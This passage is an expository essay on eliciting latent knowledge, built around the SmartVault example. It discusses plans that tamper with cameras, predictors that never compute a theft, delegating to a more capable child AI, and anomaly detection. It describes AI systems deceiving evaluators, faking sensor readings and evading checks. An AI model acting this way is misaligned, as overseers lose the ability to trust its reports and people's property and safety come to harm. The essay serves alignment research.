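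The proof builds on the 2024 theorem. As the agent gets closer to optimal, the errors in its model shrink, and the errors in the probabilities it assigns after an observation shrink with them. At some point it must assign the true answer a probability above one half, making that answer its best guess. In the vault, if the plan and the earlier footage establish that the burglar gets away with the diamond, a sufficiently capable predictor's best guess is that the diamond is gone.

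That would be step 6, except for an assumption in a footnote. Friedl and colleagues note that an AI might know more than people because it reasons better from the same model, perhaps with more computing power. They set this aside and assume that "all agents make optimal use of their world models". An agent in their framework therefore believes whatever its model makes most probable, however much work it would take to find that out, so the framework doesn't distinguish facts the agent has computed from facts its model merely entails. By the same standard, someone who has a six-hundred-digit number and the rules of multiplication already has correct beliefs about its prime factors, even without having computed them.

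They also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment. This excludes cases like the Game of Life predictor, which tracks cells and has no variable for the drifting object. Both assumptions suit the paper's purpose, which is to show that getting honest answers is hard even when the agent certainly has the beliefs.

The impossibility proof is a formal version of the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour is optimal whether the reward is for giving the answer most likely to be true or the one the evaluator believes. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that behave optimally in training could therefore produce either an agent that tells the truth or one that says what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every robustly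 capable agent is dishonest, because repeating those mistakes earns more reward than telling the truth.

A strategy that also examined the agent's internals might not be indifferent, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But it works only if those internals contain something to find.

### What the behaviour contains and what the agent works out

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem shows that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, but not how the agent uses the model or what the agent knows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that the term "world model" remains surprisingly ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

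This may involve as little as a lookup table. In an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and a fixed starting state, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. A table lists the right first action for each transition at 100 values of *r*, which makes 200,000 entries. Given one of these either-or goals, the agent looks up its first action and then acts at random. Cifuentes observed that this is the best possible behaviour for the goals in the proof, and Richens and colleagues say that their proof requires competence only at a small set of goals of this kind.

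The table encodes every transition probability in the environment, each as the place in a row where the entries change. But the agent reads one entry at a time and never compares entries, so it never computes a probability. It tracks the probabilities implicitly, in that they affect what it does, because whatever filled in the table got them right, but no internal state represents any of them while it runs.

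Real agents are unlikely to be tables. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no table could list them all, and a network that handles a large share of them has to reuse the same computations for many goals. A single estimate used in thousands of decisions would be a computed fact in the full sense. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to compute facts, but it depends on the network's limited size, much as Wentworth's result depends on limited memory. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 theorem limits the agent's size, and we would need experiments to find out whether trained networks work this way.

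Richens and colleagues go further in their conclusion, arguing that the world model must be encoded in the agent's activations, a network's internal values as it runs, because the policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations across all goals together. But a reporter in the vault would have to answer from a single run, and the activations on that run need only be enough to produce its action. They need not contain the probabilities, which are estimated from how the action changes from one goal to the next.

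The same gap separates the theorems from a single successful plan. If an agent chooses "at most 30" over "more than 30", an observer learns only something about which side of 30% the probability is on. An observer learns even less from the choice of the photograph plan, only that it scored higher than the other plans tried. The theorems would apply only if the owner could make other requests, such as covering the lens but keeping the diamond, letting the burglar take the diamond in full view, or putting the photograph up only after the burglar has left. A system that did all of these reliably would have to encode how the arm, the lens and the diamond are connected. The SmartVault's system has only its one score and doesn't take requests.

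## Harms that make no difference to the score

The owner of the SmartVault cares about the diamond, but the score depends only on what the sensors show. A plan can therefore do serious damage that had no effect on why the search chose it. The argument from success to knowledge starts from a prediction that came true because of the tampering, so at best it applies to harms that the score depends on.

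### Removing the harm and keeping the plan

We can test whether the score depends on a harm by holding the plan fixed, removing the harm and whatever it would have caused, and scoring the resulting sensor readings. A lower score means the plan exploited the harm, and an unchanged score means the harm was incidental. Someone who understands the building applies this test from outside, so the system never has to run it.

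Four plans with invented scores show how the test works. The replay plan feeds old footage into the camera's cable while a burglar takes the diamond. In the swap plan, the burglar takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, in view of a working camera. The door plan keeps the burglar out with a steel door, which also crushes a guard's arm in a corridor without cameras. The wire plan cuts the wire of a motion sensor that is about to report an intruder. This also disables the fire alarm, whose wire runs through the same pipe.

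| Plan | Harm removed | Score with the harm | Score without it | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old footage on the feed | 0.99 | 0.05 | Exploited |
| Replay | Theft of the diamond | 0.99 | 0.99 | Incidental |
| Swap | Fake on the pedestal | 0.98 | 0.05 | Exploited |
| Swap | Theft of the diamond | 0.98 | 0.98 | Incidental |
| Door | Injury to the guard | 0.96 | 0.96 | Incidental |
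| Wire | Dead motion sensor | 0.97 | 0.40 | Exploited |
| Wire | Dead fire alarm | 0.97 | 0.97 | Incidental |

Once the old footage is playing, the camera feed shows a diamond whether or not there is one on the pedestal. The plan exploits the replay, and the theft makes no difference to its score. So even if the argument works perfectly, it gives the owner no reason to think the predictor computed the theft, which is what the owner most wants to know about.

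The theft can happen even though it doesn't raise the score, because preventing it wouldn't either. When a burglar is at the door, a plan that replays old footage scores 0.99 whether it stops the burglar or allows the theft. Many more of these plans probably allow the theft, because stopping a burglar takes well-chosen commands.

Whether a harm is incidental or exploited doesn't depend on how bad it is, and small changes to the story can turn an incidental harm into an exploited one. Suppose the burglar in the swap plan would smash up the room on camera rather than leave empty-handed. Without the theft, the footage would show the smashing and the score would fall, so the plan now exploits the theft. Or suppose the guard was on the way to the vault and would have stood in front of the lens. Then the plan exploits the injury, because it keeps the guard out of the shot.

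### Side effects and intentions

Lawyers and philosophers similarly distinguish what people intend from the side effects of what they do. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define this distinction precisely using causal influence diagrams. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect it. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

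This test adds the outcome to a different action, whereas the removal test removes it from the chosen plan. The two tests agree on the replay plan. If the system does nothing, the camera shows the burglar walking out with the diamond and the score is 0.05. If the old footage were certain to play anyway, doing nothing would score 0.99, so the replay is intended. If the theft alone were certain, doing nothing would still score 0.05, so the theft is a side effect.

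The removal test fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a plan replays old footage and also has the burglar leave a fake. Without the replay, the camera still shows the fake, and without the fake, the feed still shows the old footage. The score stays at 0.99 either way, so the test wrongly classes both as incidental. Such plans needn't be rare, because a plan with a backup has a better expected score if the first trick might fail. The test that Ward and colleagues use classes both correctly, since either trick alone would make doing nothing just as good.

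The test has to be extended to handle the opposite case, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, illustrate with a bomb. Louis plants it at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Taken one at a time, neither death seems to be intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make another action at least as good. Here the set contains both deaths, so Louis intends both. It has to be a smallest set because otherwise true side effects could be added to it at will. Ward and colleagues use the same method.

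The removal test gives the right answer for the bomb as it stands, since removing Rufus's death lowers Louis's utility from 100 to 50. Borrowing the idea of smallest sets can extend the test to cases with backups. A plan then exploits a harm if the harm belongs to a smallest group whose joint removal lowers the score. With both the replay and the fake removed, the camera shows an empty pedestal and the score is 0.05. The theft isn't in the group, because removing it as well would put the diamond back.

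The test needs a further repair to handle a backup that is never used. Suppose the mechanical arm raises a photograph only if the replay fails, so that the score would be the same without the replay. In a standard example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. The definition of causation they use lets us hold fixed that Billy did not throw, in which case the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Similarly, if we hold the arm still in the vault and remove the replay, the score falls.

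Intentions also depend on which alternative the choice is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who gains 1 unit for every school or clinic he supports and loses 1 for the overhead of running a programme. He picks a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 8 units, over one with 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 6. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. Compared with the other programme, he seems to intend only the schools, because if the 5 schools were guaranteed, he could switch to the other programme and get 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 units instead of 8.

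The reason for choosing the swap plan also depends on the alternative. The fake is the reason to choose it over doing nothing, but the unobstructed view is the reason to choose it over the earlier plan that drops a cage over the burglar. If a clear view were guaranteed, the cage plan would do as well as the swap plan, and it uses no fake. The removal test involves no second plan, so by that test the swap plan exploits the fake whatever the alternatives were.

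Both tests depend on which variables the model uses. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, then by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. They think the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Likewise, in the wire plan, the dead alarm is incidental only if the model separates the two wires. A predictor that represented only "the pipe is severed" would have one state for both wires. If it had also learned which wires the pipe contains, the dead alarm would be merely entailed by what it represents.

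Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the variables in the agent's own model of the world. They use an old example in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to murder him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle that way. The removal test, by contrast, is about the actual building. A plan could exploit a harm for which the predictor has no variable, and by their definition the system would not have intended that harm. A formal account of intention therefore can't establish that the predictor computed an exploited harm, because it takes the agent's model as given.

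A version of the test based only on behaviour guarantees the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent acts differently. One game-playing agent had trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the right-hand end, so it did not intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the one based on the agent's model if the agent behaves optimally under every intervention and changes course only for a strictly better result. Otherwise it can mislead. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have changed what the model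 took the text to be about, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Telling the vault's system that the diamond will vanish whatever it does could have similar effects.

People can know about harms they don't intend, as Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car. Calling a harm incidental doesn't excuse it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately, mainly by how much more likely an action made the outcome than some alternative would have. By that measure, the replay plan is fully to blame for the theft if the cage would certainly have prevented it. But a system that can compute an incidental harm may have no reason to do so.

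### The lazy predictor

The forum post *Is ELK enough?*, which reports joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a competent predictor that does not compute the theft of a diamond from a vault. Suppose a plan undetectably captures all the sensors. From then on they receive whatever they would have recorded if the system had done nothing, which in the post's example includes the diamond in the vault. The post calls this "going into the matrix". Later steps of the plan may do anything except restore the sensors, so some such plans leave the diamond alone and others have it stolen.

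To predict the footage, the predictor needs to track the fictional diamond that the sensors will show, but no longer the real one. Since the fictional diamond behaves just as the real one would have if the system had done nothing, the predictor can reuse the variable that represented the real diamond. The model then contains only one diamond, so after a theft even a direct translator would report that the diamond is in the vault.

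The plan given to the predictor entails where the real diamond goes, but training doesn't push the predictor to work it out. After the capture, the probability of any footage is the same whether or not someone has stolen the diamond, so a predictor that works out the theft gets no lower loss than one that doesn't. This is also why the lazy predictor doesn't strictly violate the goal that Christiano and colleagues set for ELK, which is only that the system should not give an answer it "knows" to be worse than another. One of their signs that a system knows a fact is that the fact affects its loss, and the theft doesn't affect the predictor's loss.

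The post claims only that lazy predictors are possible, somewhat more efficient than the alternative, and just as accurate, not that they are likely. It also suggests a remedy. Reusing the variable is safe only if nothing will restore the sensors, so the predictor must have worked out whether anything will, and the owner can ask whether anyone has tampered with them. This matches the removal test, under which the plan exploits the capture and the theft is incidental. But the remedy works only if the predictor has an internal state that a reporter can translate. A predictor that relied on a learned switch, like the earlier one with two routines, might have no such state.

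### Leaving the tampering to another agent

The post's second step makes the question about tampering harder to answer as well. The plan builds another AI, a "child" more capable than the predictor, and leaves the rest to it. The predictor can't foresee what the child will do, but it can foresee that the sensors will show what they would have shown if the system had done nothing. The post compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can't predict his moves but can predict that you will lose. A lazy predictor might stop tracking the building once the child exists. It might then never compute whether the child captures the sensors, which would leave no variable for a reporter to read.

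If the child tampers, the removal test classes the tampering as exploited, because without it the same burglary would leave the camera showing an empty pedestal. But the predictor only has to conclude that the child will get the footage to look right, which would also be true of a child that protected the diamond. So a plan can exploit a harm that the predictor never computed.

The owner could ask whether the plan builds an AI capable of tampering. That would expose this plan, but it follows a question about the diamond and another about the sensors, and each new kind of plan seems to need a question one step further removed. According to the post, such a question seems to exist every time, so the problem has not been shown to be impossible. The concern it raises is that the owner would have to know the whole series in advance.

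The Alignment Research Center considers the same kind of plan in its essay on robust sensors. However robust the sensors are, the chance of tampering with them by accident is at least as high as the chance of building an agent that wants to tamper, and building one is always a fairly simple action. The Center is not very discouraged by this. The new agent must itself do something deliberate, which suggests that an efficient way to detect the tampering exists. The Center also thinks people could watch for signs of delegation and have friendly systems build agents to defend the sensors. It warns against abandoning an approach early over such cases, since separate tactics can often handle them. The argument that efficient detection exists is less help to an owner who must approve the plan before the new agent is built. A detection procedure inside a more capable future system may be efficient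 for that system but unavailable to the predictor that has to judge the plan now.

In the comments on *Is ELK enough?*, one reader asked how any of this leads to disaster. An AI that doesn't know something may well answer wrongly, the reader argued, but it also can't use knowledge it lacks to turn on anyone. The reader also asked why nobody had applied safety techniques when building the child. The post's author replied that the predictor and the planner are separate, so the planner could be preparing the betrayal while the predictor hadn't worked it out because it had no need to.

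The reader had been imagining a different design, in which a single network does most of the computation in shared layers and three small heads use the result: one predicts, one plans and one answers questions. Nearly everything relevant that the planner uses would be in the shared layers, where the reporter could reach it. For extra safety, the reporter could also receive the planner's activations and weights. The author accepted that the examples would not really apply to such a system and described the post as "basically a hardness result for ELK" without access to the planner, adding that the original problem does not list such access as a requirement.

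Another commenter objected that in the usual design the planner comes after the predictor and the reporter, and could try every sequence of actions. The commenter asked why a planner that picks plans on the reporter's advice would be under any pressure to find one that is secretly bad. The first reader questioned where the candidate plans would come from. The reader argued that an overseer who sees only a separate planner's output is at a disadvantage because they lack the planner's information about how and why it chose its actions, much as plagiarism is easy to commit but hard to detect from the text alone. The reader preferred to have people judge a proposed plan using the reporter, and then train the planner on their judgments.

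Access to the planner would help if the planner had worked out the harm, as it would have if it had deliberately hired a thief. It wouldn't help with a loop that tries every plan, because the loop stores only a plan and a score. The objection about pressure is also right, but it doesn't cover incidental theft, which can happen without any pressure towards theft. It takes only a burglar and a score that is the same whether or not the theft happens, and then perhaps neither the predictor nor the planner has computed the theft.

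### Asking why the footage looks right

The owner may not need to hear about the theft. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues limit their aim to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what happened. They mainly want the reporter to reveal what caused the footage. A person who sees a diamond on camera assumes that the diamond stayed where it was and a working camera recorded it. The reporter must be able to distinguish this history from every other history that would produce the same footage, but it need not say which of the others is true. They would even accept the answer that the footage came out that way by chance, as long as the owner learns that the expected history is false.

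Narrow elicitation protects the explanations that people already rely on. In one illustration, a man called Bob says that the capital of France is Paris. If a tiny machine in his brain had computed the answer and made his neurons produce it, it would be plainly wrong to say that he answered because he learned it in school, even if nobody could understand the machine. But if Bob picked 7 as a random number after tiny machines nudged him towards it, "randomness" would be an acceptable explanation, because people had no better one to begin with.

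This is a good reply to the replay plan. The footage comes from a recording, so it doesn't have the expected history, and the owner can reject the plan without anyone having computed the theft. The swap plan fails the same check because, as with the swapped chair, the image stays the same only because someone made a matching replacement. Christiano thinks it may be fundamentally impossible to steal the diamond and have it appear undisturbed on camera for the normal reason. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* narrows the task in much the same way, concentrating on whether there is a screen in front of the camera as an example of plans that separate what people observe from the parts of the world they care about.

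Asking for the expected history might also end the series of questions, since footage that looks right only because a child AI arranged it lacks that history too. For this to work, the reporter has to find the point where the predictor stopped modelling the room and began to rely on the child. After that point, the lazy predictor's computation may look just like its ordinary one. Another drawback is that the check would reject a plan that replayed old footage while keeping the diamond safe.

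The check would not reveal the injury to the guard in the corridor. Under the door plan, the diamond is on the pedestal, the camera works, and the footage has exactly the history that the owner assumes, so the check finds nothing wrong. Similarly, it would expose the dead motion sensor but not the dead fire alarm. A theft after a replay is incidental because tampering has hidden it, so detecting the tampering is enough to alert the owner, whereas the guard's injury is incidental because no sensor was ever going to record it. The owner can still ask directly whether anyone got hurt, and the question is clear enough for narrow elicitation, but the predictor may not have computed the answer. A camera in the corridor would make the injury affect the footage, at least until some plan captured that camera too.

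### When the predictor would follow the diamond anyway

Laziness helps a predictor only if the sensors stay captured. Suppose the recording might run out before morning, after which the camera would show the real pedestal. A lazy predictor that had reused its diamond variable would confidently predict a diamond, giving an empty pedestal a probability of, say, 1%. If loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, its loss on seeing the empty pedestal would be −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Even if the feed came back after only one theft in a hundred, that would add 0.046 to the average loss over such thefts. A predictor that kept track of the real diamond would avoid nearly all of this. Whether training removes such a small error depends on how often these cases occur and what else the network could use its capacity for.

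The predictor may also have to do a lot of work to establish that the sensors will stay captured. The burglar could trip over the cable that carries the old footage, so the predictor has to track the burglar's movements around the room. Those movements depend on where the diamond is, because the burglar searches until finding it and then leaves. The predictor might well compute the theft, then, in concluding that the feed is secure. It would have much less reason to compute the theft if the recording were played from a sealed room next door.

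A predictor may also compute facts about the diamond because using the same routine for every plan is simpler. It has to track objects whenever the camera is working, and training would have to add a mechanism to turn that tracking off once someone had captured the feed. Other outputs could depend on the tracking too. If the network also predicts what a street camera will show, for example, which car pulls up may depend on whether the burglar is carrying the diamond. These are reasons to expect many predictors to compute more than their scores require, but whether a predictor does so depends on how it is built and trained, and a successful plan is not evidence that it does.

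Developers could try to make the diamond's presence affect the predictor's score by checking on it afterwards. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers installing sensors or running experiments, such as having another AI guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. If the predictor had to predict the X-ray image, it would need to track what was really in the room. The first problem the essay raises is that someone may also have tampered with the sensors that record the experiment. If the X-ray image is fake too, the predictor can again predict everything correctly without working out where the diamond is.

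## Predictions that do not reveal why they come true

A lazy predictor can leave out a theft because nothing it has to predict depends on the theft. Tampering looks harder to leave out, because the footage does depend on it. But a calculation can give the right result because of a fact that none of its steps computes. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 essay on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano gives an example from number theory that is small enough to check by hand.

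### A search that returns 561

A prime number is divisible only by 1 and itself, and every other whole number above 1 is composite. Finding the divisors of a large number is slow, but the Fermat test doesn't need them. To test *n*, it raises a smaller number *a* (the base) to the power *n*, divides the result by *n* and keeps the remainder. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Primes pass with every base, and most composite numbers soon fail. For example, with base 2, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2 when divided by 15, so the test shows that 15 is composite without finding its divisors 3 and 5.

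A few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass with every base. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1, or 560. By Fermat's little theorem, *a*¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, unless *a* is a multiple of 11. Since 560 is a multiple of 10, *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves 1, so *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *a* is a multiple of 11, both leave 0. The same argument works for 3 and 17, because 560 is also a multiple of 2 and 16. So *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561. A prime *n* passes for a simpler reason, since its only prime factor is *n* and *n* − 1 always divides itself.

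Suppose a program counts up from 4 and returns the first number that passes with every base and whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. It returns 561, whose digits add up to 12. Only multiples of 3 meet the condition on the digits, so it rules out every prime above 3, even though it looks harmless. Without that condition, fewer than 1% of the numbers below 10,000 that pass are composite, since that range contains 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers. The error comes from searching for a property that is rare among primes (here, impossible) and common among composite numbers.

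With base 2, the test gets from 2 to 2⁵⁶¹ in nine steps. Each step squares the last remainder and sometimes doubles the result. Starting from 2, the remainders are 4, 16, 256, 359, 263, 166, 67, 1 and 2. The last one equals the base, so 561 passes. None of the remainders is 3, 11 or 17, the prime factors of 561, and no step checks 561 for factors.

The parts correspond to the SmartVault as follows.

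| Search for a number | Search for a plan |
|---|---|
| A number | A plan |
| The Fermat test | The predictor |
| The number passes | The predicted footage shows a diamond |
| The number is prime | The diamond is safe |
| It is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the camera |
| The condition on the digits | Any further demand, such as that the system can actually carry out the plan |
| Counting up from 4 | The search |

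The program satisfies all the premises of the argument from success to knowledge. It chose 561 because 561 passes, and 561 passes only because of how its factors are related to 560. The result is correct, since *a*⁵⁶¹ does leave the remainder *a*, and it isn't luck, because the test computes the remainder correctly for every number.

Even step 5, the dependence, holds. Before it reached 561, the program rejected 231, which is 3 × 11 × 7 and also has a suitable digit sum, because 6 does not divide 230. So the program's choice depended on whether the third factor was 17 or 7, though it never computed either. But step 6 fails. No state in the program represents the fact that 561 is composite, which merely follows from the number itself, and the output would have been the same for a prime.

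Christiano calls the corresponding situation in an AI system extremely weird. In his version the sensors show smiling human faces, and a predictor that handled faces the way the Fermat test handles primes would have only a very weak understanding of what a face is. Primality may also be a special case, because it is more like a raw fact than a scene whose parts a predictor has to follow. Christiano is reluctant to excuse such a system on the grounds that it doesn't know about the tampering and so hasn't been dishonest, because it could still come up with creative plans that disempower people, and "knowledge" is vague enough that almost any failure could be excused by a suitable definition.

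### A stronger test

The Miller–Rabin test shows that 561 is composite with nearly the same arithmetic. After 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, the test halves the exponent and checks again. 2²⁸⁰ also leaves 1, so it halves the exponent once more, and 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. So 67² must leave a remainder of 1, and it does, since 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1.

That couldn't happen if 561 were prime. 561 divides 67² − 1, which equals 66 × 68. A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but 561 divides neither 66 nor 68. For a prime *n*, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1, whereas a composite number like 561 has several others. It is easy to prove that a random base is fairly likely to produce one of these. Here, 67 also lets us find factors of 561, which shares the divisor 33 with 66 and the divisor 17 with 68.

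The Fermat test's list of remainders already contains this evidence, 67 followed by 1, but the test doesn't compare the two. Whether the evidence appears depends on how the program computes the power. Another common method squares repeatedly to get 2, 2², 2⁴ and so on up to 2⁵¹², then multiplies together the powers whose exponents add up to 561 (512 + 32 + 16 + 1). Its remainders don't include 67. The two programs give the same result for every number, but an observer who read their internal states could tell that 561 is composite from the first program's remainders and would have to do further arithmetic with the second's.

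People had the Fermat test for centuries before they found an efficient test without its false positives in the 1970s. Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the first test into the second automatically. A general method for doing so would seem to give us a fundamental insight into primes without having any facts about numbers built into it, which is a lot to expect.

The stronger tests are also somewhat more complicated, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, might find the Fermat test and miss the others. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights little by little to reduce its loss. Christiano hopes that the strong test has a short description once the weak one is available, perhaps just a pointer to certain parts of it with the instruction to randomize them. The strong test he has in mind replaces the number *a* with *a* + *X*, for an unknown *X*, and checks whether (*a*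 + *X*)ⁿ and *a* + *X*ⁿ still agree. If the pointer took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, a training process that could find the weak test might well find the strong one too. That wouldn't be decisive, because one test could still be easier for gradient descent to learn than the other.

Benton, commenting on the essay, notes that "distinguishing mechanisms" could mean two things. It could mean that a given model has a distinguisher, an efficient procedure for identifying which mechanism the model used on an input, or that a single efficient procedure can produce a distinguisher for any model. Miller–Rabin shows that the Fermat test has a distinguisher, but nobody knows a general method that would have produced it. The vault's owner needs something closer to the general method, because a distinguisher that nobody can find won't stop a burglary.

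### Jobs, people and determinants

Christiano gives another example of a calculation that depends on something it never makes explicit. Suppose each of 20 people can do some of 20 jobs. A perfect matching gives everyone a job they can do, with no two people in the same job. The calculation uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each job. Each cell holds a random nonzero number if the person can do the job and 0 otherwise.

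The determinant of the table is a sum of products, some with a minus sign. Each product corresponds to one way of assigning the jobs, and it is zero if anyone gets a job they can't do. So if the determinant isn't zero, there must be a perfect matching. There are more than two quintillion ways of assigning 20 jobs, but the standard method computes the determinant in a few thousand arithmetic operations, without going through the assignments. A nonzero determinant doesn't show who should do which job.

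A determinant can be zero because there is no matching, or because there are matchings whose products happen to cancel. With two people and two jobs, the rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) give 1 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 0, although both people can do both jobs. In a comment on his other 2022 essay, Christiano points out that these cases are easy to tell apart by keeping the zeros where they are, replacing the other numbers with new random ones, and computing the determinant again. In this example, changing the 6 to a 7 gives 1. If there were no matching, the determinant would stay at zero whatever the new numbers were. This is much the sort of fix he hopes for in the prime number case, since it only randomizes part of an existing calculation.

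These examples weaken the intuition that hidden structure must be at least partly explicit to affect a calculation's output. But both have an efficient distinguisher. When Christiano wrote the essay, he had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked one.

### Asking whether the reason is normal

Asking the predictor whether someone has tampered with the camera is a poor safeguard if it might never compute the answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead checks whether the predictor produced its prediction in the normal way. This is related to the check on the footage's expected history, but it examines the predictor's own calculation.

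Christiano starts with training cases where the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Developers look for a mechanistic explanation of why the predictor outputs consistent pictures of a diamond in these cases. When the predictor later predicts a diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation covers that prediction, and reject the plan if it doesn't. This can work even if the predictor has no stored belief about the harm, as long as its calculation is different when the diamond is fake and someone can detect the difference.

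One of the toy problems he proposes uses the Game of Life. Two sensors in a 100-by-100 grid report whether the cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75) are alive. Whenever the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first in the training cases, the cause is a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, travelling from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. Like the earlier Game of Life predictor, the model may have no variable for gliders. But in the training cases a trail of live cells connects the sensors, and an explanation that relied on this trail would not cover the new case.

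Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons why looking for unusual activity inside the network wouldn't be enough. Simple outlier detection treats all directions in a network's activations as equally important, although some affect its behaviour far more than others. An anomaly may also show up only in a complicated combination of activations. ARC hoped to find the features that explain why a model does well on trusted cases, and then try to predict its result on the new case from those features alone. If they aren't sufficient to predict the result, something else must be contributing to it.

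A large network will probably have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and nobody will have labelled them as good or bad. Christiano's proposal needs only a limit on how often the bad ones operate in training. If the limit is 0.5%, the developers consider every subset of the reasons that accounts for at least 99.5% of the diamonds predicted in training. They reject the plan if any of these subsets fails to explain the new prediction.

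Suppose, using invented numbers, that the diamond appears in 90% of training cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.9% because a defence worked, and in 0.1% because of tampering. The reasons other than tampering account for 99.9% of cases, so the developers reject any plan that relies on tampering. The reasons other than defences account for only 90.1%, so every qualifying subset of the reasons must include defences, and the developers can accept a plan to defend the diamond. But if nobody had tried to steal it in 99.6% of cases and a defence had worked in only 0.3%, a subset without defences would account for 99.7%, and the developers would have to reject a good defence too.

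This is a serious limitation, because people often want an AI system to do something new. The commenter Vaniver gave the example of a cure for an incurable cancer, where there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano answered that only the patient's appearance on camera has to come about in the normal way, and the cause of their good health can be new.

He has a tentative way of separating the two. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate as well as in front of a camera. A quiet night and a clever defence both affect the two sensors by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a robber who fakes the readings affects each sensor without going through the diamond. He would trace the agreement between the sensors back to the point where their causes meet, and ignore what happened before that. Whether this can be made to work depends on exactly what an explanation is, which was still unsettled.

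### When the normal explanation covers too much

Apart from his worry about defining knowledge, Ramana Kumar objected that the normal explanation might also apply to tampered cases. The explanation is in terms of circuits and weights, so it involves real diamonds only to the extent that something in the network corresponds to them. The part that seems to represent objects staying in place may be a group of circuits that only behaved that way in training. On a new input, those circuits could produce the same picture of a diamond through the same computation, even with no diamond in the vault.

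Christiano replied that it isn't a problem if *some* explanation covers both the training cases and the tampered one. The method looks for any explanation that covers the training cases but not the tampered one, and finding one is enough to reject the plan. He also couldn't see how Kumar's scenario would work in detail. He asked whether the robber has swapped the diamond, altered the cameras or done something beyond human understanding, and what circuit would naturally capture both that and an ordinary diamond sitting still. If the predictor is wrong about what the camera will show, developers can train it on the new data. He tentatively thought the scenario can't happen, but he wanted to see attempts at a concrete example.

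Vikrant Varma raised the case of a model that always considers whether to deceive people and, throughout training, always decides against it. Its deliberations are then part of the normal explanation of its behavior. Christiano answered that the explanation could replace the outcome of these deliberations with a fixed "tell the truth". This trimmed explanation still accounts for everything the model did in training, but it can't account for a lie, so the method would flag the lie.

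That seems a good answer to Varma, because the decision to deceive is a separate piece of the calculation that can be held fixed. The Fermat test has no such piece, since it uses the same squaring and doubling for 7 and 561 and skips no step for Carmichael numbers. The explanation of why primes pass depends on their being prime, so in principle it doesn't cover 561. But to apply it, someone has to find out whether 561 is prime, which requires a better test than the Fermat test.

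Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) that existing detectors could separate normal from anomalous behaviour very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They think the techniques may already be useful where the stakes are low. These results are stronger evidence about the detectors available in 2025 than about whether the mechanisms can be distinguished.

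### Is there always a way to tell?

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's "plan A" relied on the claim that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would apply to every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and dynamical systems as well as neural networks, and few claims that broad turn out to be true. The lack of a counterexample was some evidence for it, but not very strong evidence, because nobody could say precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct.

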